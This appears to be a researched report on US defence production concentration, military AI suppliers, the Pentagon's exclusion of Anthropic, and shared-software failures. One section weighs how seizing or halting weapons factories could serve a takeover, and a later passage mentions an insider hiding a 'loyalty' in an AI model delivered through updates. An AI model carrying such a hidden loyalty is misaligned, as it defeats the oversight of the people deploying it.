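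An accident further up the supply chain shut down one of the country's two sources of ammonium perchlorate for more than a year. This oxidiser accounts for most of the weight of a typical solid propellant, and in 1988 the only two American plants that made it were both in Henderson, Nevada. On May 4, explosions destroyed one of them, killing two people and injuring hundreds. The owner rebuilt in Utah, where production began in 1989. The surviving producer kept rocket production from stopping altogether. In 1998 the owner of the Utah plant bought its rival's perchlorate business, which left one large American producer for many years.

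Military explosives are nearly as concentrated as motors. The Army's Holston plant in Tennessee, which BAE Systems operates, has long been the only large American source of RDX and HMX, the explosives in most modern warheads. Allied countries make both, though perhaps not enough to replace Holston in a major war. The United States stopped producing TNT, an older explosive that can fill some shells and bombs, in the 1980s. The Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky in 2024 and expected it to take about four years. A stoppage at Holston would affect artillery shells, which don't work without explosive, more than PAC-3, which relies on collision and needs little.

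Likewise, only one plant in the country, in Lima, Ohio, builds or fully rebuilds the Abrams tank. But the Army already has thousands of these tanks, and for decades Lima has mostly upgraded old hulls. Closing the plant for a year would delay upgrades and exports, though units would keep the tanks they have. The plant would become a single point of failure only in a war long and destructive enough to use up the tanks in storage.

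Lockheed Martin assembles F-35s in Fort Worth, and smaller lines in Italy and Japan also do final assembly. The programme produces 156 aircraft a year, according to *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (Scanlon, 2026). If all assembly stopped for three months, the programme would produce about 39 fewer aircraft, while more than a thousand are already in service. The overseas lines could not make up for lost production at Fort Worth, and they depend on many of the same parts. If production of the Pratt & Whitney engine stopped, for instance, all three lines would stop once the spare engines ran out.

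### What the war with Iran used up

The war that began on February 28, 2026 tested these limits. American forces hit more than 12,000 targets before a ceasefire on April 7, and heavy fighting resumed in July. To stop Iranian ballistic missiles, American forces used two interceptors in particular, Patriot and the longer-range THAAD, which Lockheed Martin also makes.

The Pentagon keeps its stocks secret, so the most detailed public figures are estimates by CSIS. *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle* (Winkie and Cohen, 2026) reports that the United States had about 2,200 modern Patriot interceptors and 452 THAAD interceptors before the war. By late July, it had fewer than 827 Patriot interceptors and fewer than 278 THAAD interceptors. Three people familiar with Pentagon data told Winkie and Cohen that the estimates were close to the government's own. The numbers are still uncertain. In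 May, CSIS thought that the war had used up to 290 THAAD interceptors, but its July figures imply a total of 174 to 218, even though the fighting had continued.

The Congressional Budget Office made a similar estimate for a longer period, putting the loss at between one-half and two-thirds of American missile interceptors since June 2025, according to a summary alongside Defense Daily's *L3Harris Cuts Ribbon On New Rocket Motor Facility To Support GMLRS*. That period includes the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, in which American forces reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, as CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* recounts.

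By a rough calculation, it would take more than four years to replace the Patriot interceptors that American forces had used by late July. They had used at least 1,370. At 650 a year, the factory could make that many in a little over two years, but only about half go to the United States because allies have placed orders too.

Park's estimates from May cover seven munitions, including the ship-launched SM-3 and SM-6 interceptors and PrSM, a new ground-launched missile. They predate the July fighting, so some of the interceptor dates may now be too early.

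| Munition | Yearly production, May 2026 | Planned yearly capacity | Expected return to pre-war stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | under 200 | over 1,000 | late 2030 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | end of 2029 |
| PAC-3 MSE | about 650 | 2,000 | after mid-2029 |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | not given | not given | early 2029 |
| JASSM | near its maximum | not given | within about a year |
| PrSM | near its maximum | not given | within months |

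The White House denied that there was a shortage. Its spokeswoman told Military Times that the military had more than enough munitions and that think tanks lacked access to secret information (*US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*, 2026). CSIS agreed that the United States had enough for any plausible course of the Iran war, but was more worried about a second war, especially with China, before the stocks recovered. *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that the military still had vast numbers of short-range offensive missiles, but that these cannot shoot down a ballistic missile.

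The shortage seems to have affected decisions well before any stock ran out. Commanders stopped firing at some missiles that were heading for empty parts of their bases, according to reporting that Winkie and Cohen cite. *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes how the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and how a lack of interceptors reportedly helped persuade President Trump to call off a major attack in July. By November, when Trump was considering whether to resume the war, Park judged some stocks to be in good shape and a few critically short (*Munition Inventories*, 2026).

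How quickly a missile stock recovers seems to depend on past orders as well as on the number of manufacturers. JASSM has a single maker, as PAC-3 and Tomahawk do, and American forces fired more than 1,100 of them. Its stock should still recover quickly, because the Air Force had bought nearly 500 a year for a decade and many were already on order. Over similar periods, the Pentagon bought an average of 225 Patriot interceptors a year and only 86 Tomahawks. Raytheon was making fewer than 200 Tomahawks a year mainly because its customers had ordered so few.

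Years of small orders therefore caused much of the shortage. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* likewise counts the war as only one of six causes. Concentration could still have slowed the recovery, since a second qualified motor maker would have given the Pentagon another plant to expand. But a second maker would also have needed steady orders, and 86 missiles a year would hardly have kept two production lines busy.

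### Announced, funded and delivered

The Pentagon and its suppliers have responded with a long series of agreements. A framework agreement records only what both sides intend. The funding is not firm until Congress has provided it and officials have committed it to a contract, and the capacity does not exist until a plant is producing at the promised rate.

The Pentagon has paid the $1 billion it promised L3Harris's missile business. L3Harris (2026) announced in April that the deal had closed. In return, the Pentagon received preferred securities that turn into ordinary shares when the business is listed on the stock market, plus rights to buy more shares. The company planned the listing for the second half of the year. The money will help expand plants in Arkansas, Alabama and Virginia.

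The investment gives the government an interest in the success of a company whose bids it has to judge. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Invest $1B in L3Harris Rocket Motor Business, Shares Surge* (2026) raises this as a potentially significant conflict of interest. The Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Michael Duffey, has said that the stake will not influence its purchases, but rivals such as Northrop Grumman have reason to worry. L3Harris will keep more than 80 percent of the business, and listing it separately does not add a motor maker. L3Harris's chief executive at the time, Christopher Kubasik, was therefore being generous when he told Semafor that the new company could be a first step towards breaking up a consolidated industry.

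Other companies are trying to become new sources of missile motors. Prometheus Energetics, a joint venture of the American firm Kratos and Israel's Rafael, began building a motor plant in Indiana in February 2026. Its owners have committed $175 million and expect production to start in 2027, once the plant is certified. Another motor maker, Ursa Major, plans to go public through a merger that values it at $2.3 billion (Smith, 2026, *Ursa Major to Go Public in $2.3B SPAC Merger*). The merger should close in early 2027. A new supplier can't add to production of a particular missile until the military has qualified its motor for that missile.

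The existing makers have got further, but much of their expansion is also unfinished:

| Project | Money or contract | What existed by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GMLRS motors, Camden | $216 million agreement from 2023, shared with other sites | Plant open, first motors due soon |
| PAC-3 motors | $4.7 billion, seven years, final terms not settled | New buildings in Camden under construction since June |
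| THAAD motors | $6.3 billion, seven years, final terms not settled | Expansion under way |
| PAC-3 missiles, 2,000 a year | Contract worth up to $58.6 billion | About 650 a year as of May |
| THAAD missiles, 400 a year | Framework agreement, with 857 missiles requested for fiscal 2027 | 96 a year as of May |

L3Harris has started work on the PAC-3 motor buildings in Arkansas (Singsit, 2026, *L3Harris breaks ground on new PAC-3 propulsion facilities in Arkansas*). They are among roughly 60 new facilities the company has under way. It has also been building a rocket motor plant in Virginia, mainly for the Javelin anti-tank missile, since May 2025 (Judson, 2025, *L3Harris breaks ground on new rocket motor plant in Virginia*).

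Even a finished plant's output can be hard to estimate from the outside. L3Harris says the GMLRS plant will be able to produce a motor every nine minutes. At that rate, it would make almost 14,000 motors a year with one eight-hour shift on weekdays, or more than 58,000 if it never stopped. Estimating yearly production would require knowing the plant's working hours, the supply of propellant ingredients and the size of the orders.

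Much of the money for the missiles themselves was also uncertain. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request included 3,203 Patriot interceptors and 785 Tomahawks, but it put most of the missile funding in a separate bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In the autumn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still pressing Congress for at least $350 billion by that route. Manufacturers lose time if they wait for the outcome. Military Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) repeats what Mark Cancian of CSIS told the BBC, that the missiles arriving in mid-2026 had been funded in 2023.

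The F-35 agreement of October 22, 2026 is at an even earlier stage. The Pentagon says the agreement guarantees at least 850 aircraft for the American military over ten years, but the guarantee depends on Congress approving a multi-year purchase and paying for it. Neither side has given a price. The minimum would average 85 aircraft a year, the number the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2027, whereas Congress funded 47 for fiscal 2026. Lockheed Martin will spend at least $7 billion of its own money on the programme.

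Total F-35 production, including aircraft for allies, would stay at 156 a year. So the agreement mostly offers steadier demand, which Tomahawk lacked. It also ties the Pentagon more closely to one manufacturer for another decade, and that would make it harder to shift money to a competing aircraft.

### What control of a factory would give someone

These production times weaken one version of the argument that concentrated arms production makes a takeover easier. If a group seized the PAC-3 assembly plant and its workers kept working, the production rate of 650 missiles a year would give it about 54 a month, for as long as Boeing, L3Harris and the other suppliers kept sending parts. It would also need radars, launchers and trained crews to use the missiles, which are designed to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. Seizing the F-35 line would yield about 13 aircraft a month, but no pilots,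 bombs or maintenance crews. A group that wanted force within days or weeks would do better to win over units that already have weapons.

A factory is more useful to someone who wants to withhold weapons. Stopping a rocket motor plant requires much less cooperation than running one, and could halt production of several kinds of missile. The military would feel the effect only as its stocks ran down, which would normally give the government time to respond. It would have less time if stocks were already low, as stocks of Patriot missiles were in 2026.

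Cheap drones may be different. Ukraine produces millions of small attack drones a year, largely from commercial motors, batteries and electronics, and many workshops can assemble them. They need no large rocket motor and only a small explosive charge. A group that controlled a drone factory with a large stock of parts could have thousands of weapons within weeks, and with enough automation, few people could operate them.

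Small drones cannot carry heavy warheads or fly very far, and a factory that imports its batteries can run out of them. Novelly and Williams (2026) report in *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* that experts doubt low-cost munitions will quickly solve the American shortage. Still, simpler equipment can arrive much faster than an interceptor. L3Harris delivered the first units of VAMPIRE, a counter-drone weapon that fits on a truck, to the Army two months after the order, though the design was already finished. If drones can be built that quickly, importance shifts from the number of factories toward control of the software that flies them.

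## Who supplies the software and AI in new weapons

Some new US weapons fly on software written by a company other than the one that built them. The five largest contractors still make most of the vehicles and missiles, but younger companies such as Anduril and Shield AI write a growing share of the autonomy software, which lets a vehicle or weapon act without continuous human control. Palantir supplies much of the software that commanders use to find and assign targets. The most capable general AI models come from companies that did almost no military work until recently. Several suppliers and the armed forces therefore share control of an AI-enabled weapon, and the division varies by weapon.

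### Five layers of control

An AI-enabled weapon depends on up to five layers of technology, each with its own suppliers. Few weapons use all five. The LRASM anti-ship missile, for example, doesn't need a general AI model, and after launch it runs on its own computer without a cloud connection.

| Layer | What it does | Main US suppliers | Who can change it or switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Carries the sensors and weapons | The five largest contractors, General Atomics, Anduril | The military operates it, while the maker controls the design and many spare parts |
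| Autonomy software | Steers, recognises targets, coordinates with other vehicles | Anduril, Shield AI, RTX's Collins Aerospace | The supplier writes updates, and the military decides whether to install them |
| Data and command platform | Combines sensor reports and passes targets to units | Palantir, Anduril | The supplier maintains the program, while the military decides who may use it, if the design allows that |
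| General AI model | Analyses documents, drafts plans, writes code | OpenAI, Google, xAI, and Anthropic until the Pentagon excluded it | The developer trains it and sets its terms of use |
| Cloud computing | Stores data and runs large programs | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | The company running the data centre can cut off service, though the contract may forbid it |

A supplier's power to switch off its software depends mostly on where the software runs. If the Air Force loads a program onto a drone's own computer, the supplier normally can't reach it in flight. The supplier could refuse to update the program, which would gradually become less useful as opponents changed their radars and jamming. If a service runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can stop it at once. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after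 reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

Satellite links can create the same dependence. The Times of Israel's *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry* describes restrictions on Ukraine's access to Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink network. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, has insisted that Washington was responsible for any disruption. So outsiders may see that a service has stopped without knowing whether the company or its government decided to stop it.

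Command platforms pose a different problem, because the military may own the computers and still not know what the software is doing. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer warned in an internal memo about a prototype battlefield network that Anduril was building with Palantir and others. He wrote that the Army could not control who saw which data or verify that the software was secure. These flaws in an early version gave the supplier's engineers a better view of the system than the Army had. The Army said soon after the memo that it had dealt with the problems.

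The newest software comes from developers of general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all signed deals with the Pentagon by 2025, according to Chatham House (2026), a London think tank. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a secure platform that gives its staff access to such models. The models help staff to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Missiles do not use them in flight, so their developers influence what people decide to attack more than how the weapons fly.

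The Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, Chatham House reports. Totals like this can overstate spending if they count each contract's maximum value. Microsoft's 2021 deal to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets was worth up to about $22 billion, but the Army had spent only a small part of that when Anduril took over the work in 2025.

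### The drone wingmen

The Air Force is trying to keep hardware and software separate in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. The programme's jet-powered drones will fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35, carry extra sensors and weapons, and take risks that pilots would otherwise face. On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and to Anduril for the FQ-44A, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). In 2024, the Air Force had eliminated Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman from the competition to build the first batch.

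The Air Force expects to buy more than 150 of the drones by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. It hasn't disclosed the value of the contracts or how many aircraft each company will build. The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen* reports Anduril's claim that its line can already deliver up to 150 a year. At that rate Anduril could build the whole first fleet by itself in about a year, but the figure is the company's estimate of its capacity, not a count of aircraft delivered. NDTV Profit's *Anduril, General Atomics Win Major US Air Force Deal* (2026) reports that Anduril also calls itself the first new entrant in more than 50 years to win an American fighter programme, which is true only if a semi-autonomous drone counts as a fighter.

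The Air Force is buying the autonomy software through a separate competition. It chose a pool of six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Two of them also build the aircraft, and three are among the five largest contractors or owned by one. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received funding to start immediately. They will compete in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to name one primary supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027.

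Any of the six can replace another only if their programs run on either aircraft. The Air Force therefore requires all six to follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned set of technical standards for connecting the software to the aircraft. The standards let the Air Force move software between different aircraft and update it quickly, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The Air Force can also upgrade the software without re-engineering the aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). In February 2026 the Air Force reported that it had used the architecture to integrate autonomy software into both prototypes.

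The payment terms give the Air Force further leverage. It will pay the full licence fee only if a supplier's software provides a combat capability that meets its users' needs. It can also buy licences from any of the six, including the three that received no money for the first round, at any time over the next six years.

These arrangements make it unlikely that a CCA's builder will control its AI simply because it built the aircraft. General Atomics may end up building drones that run Shield AI's software, for instance. But owning the standards does not enable the Air Force to write the software. Software that runs on another company's aircraft must still be safe to use with live weapons on that aircraft, and pilots would have to learn how it behaves. The losing companies will also have little reason to keep their software up to date after 2027 if all they have is an unused place in a contract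 pool. If Anduril wins, it will supply the software and some of the aircraft, although the Air Force set out to avoid depending on one company for both.

### Small drones and who guides them

Small drones are bringing many more manufacturers into weapons production. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Pentagon also hired Anduril, L3Harris and the start-up Swarm Aero to write software that would coordinate drones from different makers.

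Drone Dominance, a later Pentagon programme, buys cheap attack drones that destroy themselves when they hit their targets. Under a plan published in December 2025, twelve companies would supply 30,000 drones in the first phase at about $5,000 each, or $150 million in total. By the fourth phase, five companies would supply 150,000 at about $2,300 each, or $345 million. These were planned orders, and Replicator's record is a reason not to assume they will all become weapons in the field. The Army also wanted at least a million drones of various kinds within two or three years, but was buying only about 50,000 a year.

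Drone Dominance starts with many makers, and the Pentagon plans to end with fewer because larger orders for each are supposed to lower the price. Even five makers would be more than the Pentagon has for most of its missiles. Drone makers are also easier to replace than missile makers, because their drones contain mostly commercial parts.

Like the Predator, many of these drones have a pilot with a video link. They become AI-enabled only when software takes over the final approach, usually because jamming has cut the link. That software can come from another company. In 2025 the Virginia-based company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, which fit drones from different manufacturers, under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. The number of drone makers can therefore overstate the number of independent suppliers, because drones from several factories could share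 one guidance program and any fault in it.

### How much the newer firms earn

The newer companies have little revenue compared with the largest contractors. In 2024 Palantir earned about $1.2 billion from the US government, including civilian agencies, and Anduril had revenue of about $1 billion from all its customers. SIPRI's estimate of SpaceX's arms revenue, which is uncertain, is $1.8 billion. The three figures add up to about $4 billion, or about 2 percent of the roughly $210 billion in arms revenue that the five largest contractors had that year.

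But they are growing quickly. Palantir's revenue from the US government rose by more than half in 2025, to about $1.9 billion. Lockheed Martin's defence revenue that year was still almost forty times larger.

The Army has signed much bigger agreements with Palantir and Anduril. In August 2025 it combined 75 contracts with Palantir into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and in March 2026 it signed a similar agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. The Army has to pay only for what it orders. If it spent the full amounts evenly over ten years, the two companies would together receive $3 billion a year, about a fifteenth of RTX's defence revenue in 2025.

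Revenue is a poor measure of control over software, though. Each additional missile needs another motor and seeker, but copying a program costs almost nothing, so a company can supply the code for a large fleet without becoming a large contractor. The five firms' third of Pentagon contract money is therefore weak evidence of who can change how a new drone behaves.

### Vendor lock-in and the rules for military AI

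Vendor lock-in means depending on a supplier because replacing its product would be too slow or costly. It can develop unintentionally. A command post stores its data in one company's format, and other programs begin to rely on that data. Soldiers learn the system, and security officials approve it for secret information. Each step is sensible, but a competitor would have to repeat them all, so the Army could end up keeping a product it no longer considers the best.

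The Pentagon's dependence on individual contractors predates AI. It did not obtain all the technical data for the F-35 when it signed the early contracts, and it still relies on Lockheed Martin for much of the aircraft's upkeep. The common standards for the drone wingmen are meant to avoid repeating that mistake. The Army's large agreements with Palantir and Anduril are less reassuring. Combining dozens of contracts saves paperwork and can lower prices, but it also makes it easier to order the next program from the same company.

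Armed forces also lack staff who understand AI, as SIPRI points out, so they can struggle to judge what they are buying. Letting individual units make purchases may reduce bureaucracy, but the unit may have nobody who can recognize a company's exaggerated claims. Finished commercial products are quicker to obtain than systems built to military specifications, but they give the buyer less say over the design.

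Governments may also depend on their suppliers when setting rules for military AI. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) presents findings from Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun's November study of the military AI industry. Governments want companies to take part in international talks because the companies develop and maintain much of the technology. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this could lead to a form of regulatory capture, in which the companies gain undue influence over policies and standards. Governments insist that they alone make the final decisions, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that this is not enough, because officials also need the expertise to set the terms of companies' participation and to recognise lobbying presented as technical advice.

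Blanchard and Bruun's study covers established contractors, newer defence companies, large technology companies and the developers of general AI models, according to Valori's *IA militare e lobbying*, an Italian account of the study. All four groups hire former officials and use personal contacts to influence decisions. Some companies also fund research institutes, go to court or write conditions into their contracts. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that governments define what role companies may play, adopt rules for their involvement and build their own expertise.

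The study is about influence over rules, so it does not show that a company can take control of a weapon. But the lack of expertise that weakens officials in negotiations also weakens them as buyers, and a government that can't replace a supplier will find it harder to reject that supplier's advice.

*Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) finds a similar risk in the popular idea that military AI should be "lawful by design". Designers can make it easier to follow international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, but governments may come to rely too heavily on suppliers to ensure that their weapons are lawful. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also centred on who decides what an AI system may be used for.

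### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. Claude was already running on classified networks through Palantir's software. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

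TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* summarises the dispute as the Pentagon wanting Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon denied wanting either of the two prohibited uses. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful military operations could go ahead, since the law and its own policies already set limits. Officials also feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an American law firm's analysis, the government supported this fear with two examples: Claude would not answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic complained that a possible operation would break its terms.

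Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to choose targets on their own, and that relying on them would endanger soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, it worried that AI could combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent that, because the law did not yet address what the technology could do.

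In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because the government would call Claude a danger to national security in one case and essential to it in the other.

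The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, allows the government to require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. The Pentagon routinely uses this power to obtain parts for weapons. It is much less clear whether the government could use it to force an AI developer to remove its usage limits or retrain a model. Under the regulations, a supplier may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or one from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a Claude without limits. The government could have replied that usage limits are not the kind of commercial terms the regulation refers to. No court had to decide, because the Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation instead.

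On March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California permanently blocked one of the designations. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon's action was unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026).

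On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other exclusion of Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It could reach a different result because the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority held that the Pentagon did not have to prove hostile intent, and concluded that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

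The appeals court also considered how much control a developer keeps after delivery. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The court still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals that the court cited. The court's reasoning could apply to nearly every supplier of a general AI model, since all of them train their models and most update them. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government could now also use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

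By mid-November 2026 Anthropic had challenged the ruling, and the designation remained in force. The Pentagon had set September 30 as the deadline for ending all its activities involving Anthropic. Contractors have to remove Claude from their defence work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

So far in the dispute, Anthropic has kept its limits on Claude but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon has not gotten Claude on its own terms. The Pentagon did show that it could exclude a supplier that disobeyed it, and the threat of exclusion will probably make other companies more cautious about setting limits.

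The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other companies made comparable models. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the February deadline. It accepted the "lawful purposes" wording but said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Even with substitutes available, the Pentagon set its deadline for removing Claude almost seven months after the designation. Replacing the only approved autonomy software on a fleet of combat drones could take longer, and the drones might be grounded in the meantime.

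## Shared software and failures that hit many weapons at once

A fault in that software could also ground the drones, with much less warning than a contract dispute. If the PAC-3 assembly line stops, the Army gets no new missiles but can still use the ones it has, whereas a bad software update affects weapons already in service. It may disable them or send them after the wrong target, which can be worse because the crew may not notice in time.

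Shared software can be a single point of failure, even though it is usually quicker to repair than a factory. A programmer who finds a fault may correct it in hours, while replacing a rocket motor plant takes years, but a few hours without air defences could decide a battle.

### Why three brands may not be three systems

An air base might buy three makes of interceptor drone so that if one fails, the others can still defend it. That works only if the three fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several units their owner expected to fail independently.

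Suppose each make has a 2 percent chance of failing on any given night. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same night is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008, or 0.0008%

That is about one night in 340 years. Now suppose all three use the same image-recognition program, which fails on 1 percent of nights and disables all of them. On the other 99 percent of nights the drones can still fail for their own separate reasons, so the chance of losing all three is

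0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000008 ≈ 0.01, or about 1%

The base would lose all three on three or four nights a year, about 1,250 times as often as before. Someone testing one make at a time might hardly notice, because each make's failure rate would rise only from 2 percent to about 3 percent. Buying two more makes that use the same program wouldn't help, since the chance of losing all five would still be about 1 percent.

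The average number of failures also doesn't show how many weapons could fail at once. Suppose each of the roughly 1,000 drone wingmen that the Air Force plans had a 1 percent chance of failing on a mission. If the failures were independent, about ten drones would fail, and the number would almost never exceed 25. If a shared program caused all the failures, the average would still be ten, but all 1,000 drones would fail on one mission in a hundred and none would fail on the rest.

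If three companies' weapons run the same model or code library, one flaw can affect all of them, so counting companies can understate the risk of simultaneous failure. It can also overstate that risk. Lockheed Martin builds both the F-35 fighter and the PAC-3 interceptor, but a bug in the F-35's software need not affect the PAC-3.

### An update that crashed 8.5 million computers

An accident of this kind happened on July 19, 2024, when CrowdStrike, whose software protects computers against hackers, sent its customers a faulty update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included hospitals and airlines. Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024) reports that some television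 broadcasts also went off the air. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, based on times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the program. One part expected 21 pieces of information, but the other supplied only 20. Customers had been running this code since February without trouble because the first updates never used the 21st item. The July update did, so the program tried to read information that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. The number of machines online took about ten days to return to roughly its usual level.

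The company had tested the code in several ways, but its tests accepted any value for the 21st item, so they never exposed the gap. A separate automatic check approved the July update because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 items. The safeguards failed together because they shared this mistaken assumption, much as the three makes of drone do in the example.

### Unfinished software in the F-35 fleet

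Delays to one piece of software have also kept part of the F-35 fleet out of combat. Newer jets have a set of computers and displays called Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3. To make the TR-3 software stable enough to fly, the F-35 programme switched off some combat functions that older jets already had, and the armed services agreed to accept the jets in that state. *F-35 Lightning II*, a March 2026 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that the American services had received 812 F-35s by the end of September 2025. Of these, 158, or almost a fifth, were TR-3 jets, and none of those was ready for combat.

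The share of time in which jets across the whole F-35 fleet could perform all their missions also fell, from 38 percent in fiscal 2021 to 25 percent in fiscal 2025, according to *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Air Force officials blamed the latest decline partly on new jets that arrived unfit for missions because of software delays, and partly on scarce parts and corrosion.

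On the older jets, the latest software version needed at least thirteen rounds of work, though the programme had planned three. Testers stopped work on it in February 2024 because it was so unstable, and resumed only in part that October. In fiscal 2025 they filed 17 deficiency reports on it, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in previous versions. The testers found these faults before the version reached ordinary squadrons, which protected the fleet, but pilots had to wait years for its improvements.

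F-35s have several configurations, so a fault in the newest computers might not affect older jets. But the first TR-3 software was largely the existing software moved to new computers, and old flaws could have moved with it. The F-35 is also replacing several earlier aircraft, including the F-16 and the Harrier. When the services flew more types, a software fault in one was unlikely to ground the rest.

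### When an attacker controls the supplier

A hostile government can use a supplier's updates to reach all of the supplier's customers. Russia's foreign intelligence service did this to SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Between March and June 2020, customers installed official Orion updates without knowing that the updates gave Russian spies a way into their systems. A security firm found the first evidence in November, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022).

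SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, but that the hackers broke into fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The hackers' main purpose was espionage, though GAO warned that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations.

People usually notice an accidental failure when machines stop working, but an attacker can wait and choose the victims and the moment. Spies have good reason to use only a small part of their access, since every extra victim makes discovery more likely. Someone who wanted to disable an air force at the start of a war would have the opposite incentive and might use all of their access at once.

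Orion managed computer networks and did not steer weapons, so the case is better evidence of how many customers one supplier can reach than of how easily someone could sabotage a missile. Many weapons receive updates rarely and only after military approval. But the military could still approve an update containing a fault that the supplier itself cannot detect, or a loyalty that an insider has hidden in an AI model.

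### The same mistake in every copy

An AI model can also produce a common-cause failure while running exactly as its makers intended. Suppose a recognition model mistakes a new type of allied truck for an enemy missile launcher. Every drone with that model will make the same mistake under the same conditions. If a commander sends another of these drones to check, it will probably make the same identification, which adds very little evidence that the first was correct.

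There seems to be no public case of a whole fleet of weapons making such a mistake. The best evidence comes from language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of tests, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and mostly harder questions with up to ten choices, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

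Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but more accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A military that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than it hoped for. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, so a buyer who chose both as a precaution would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

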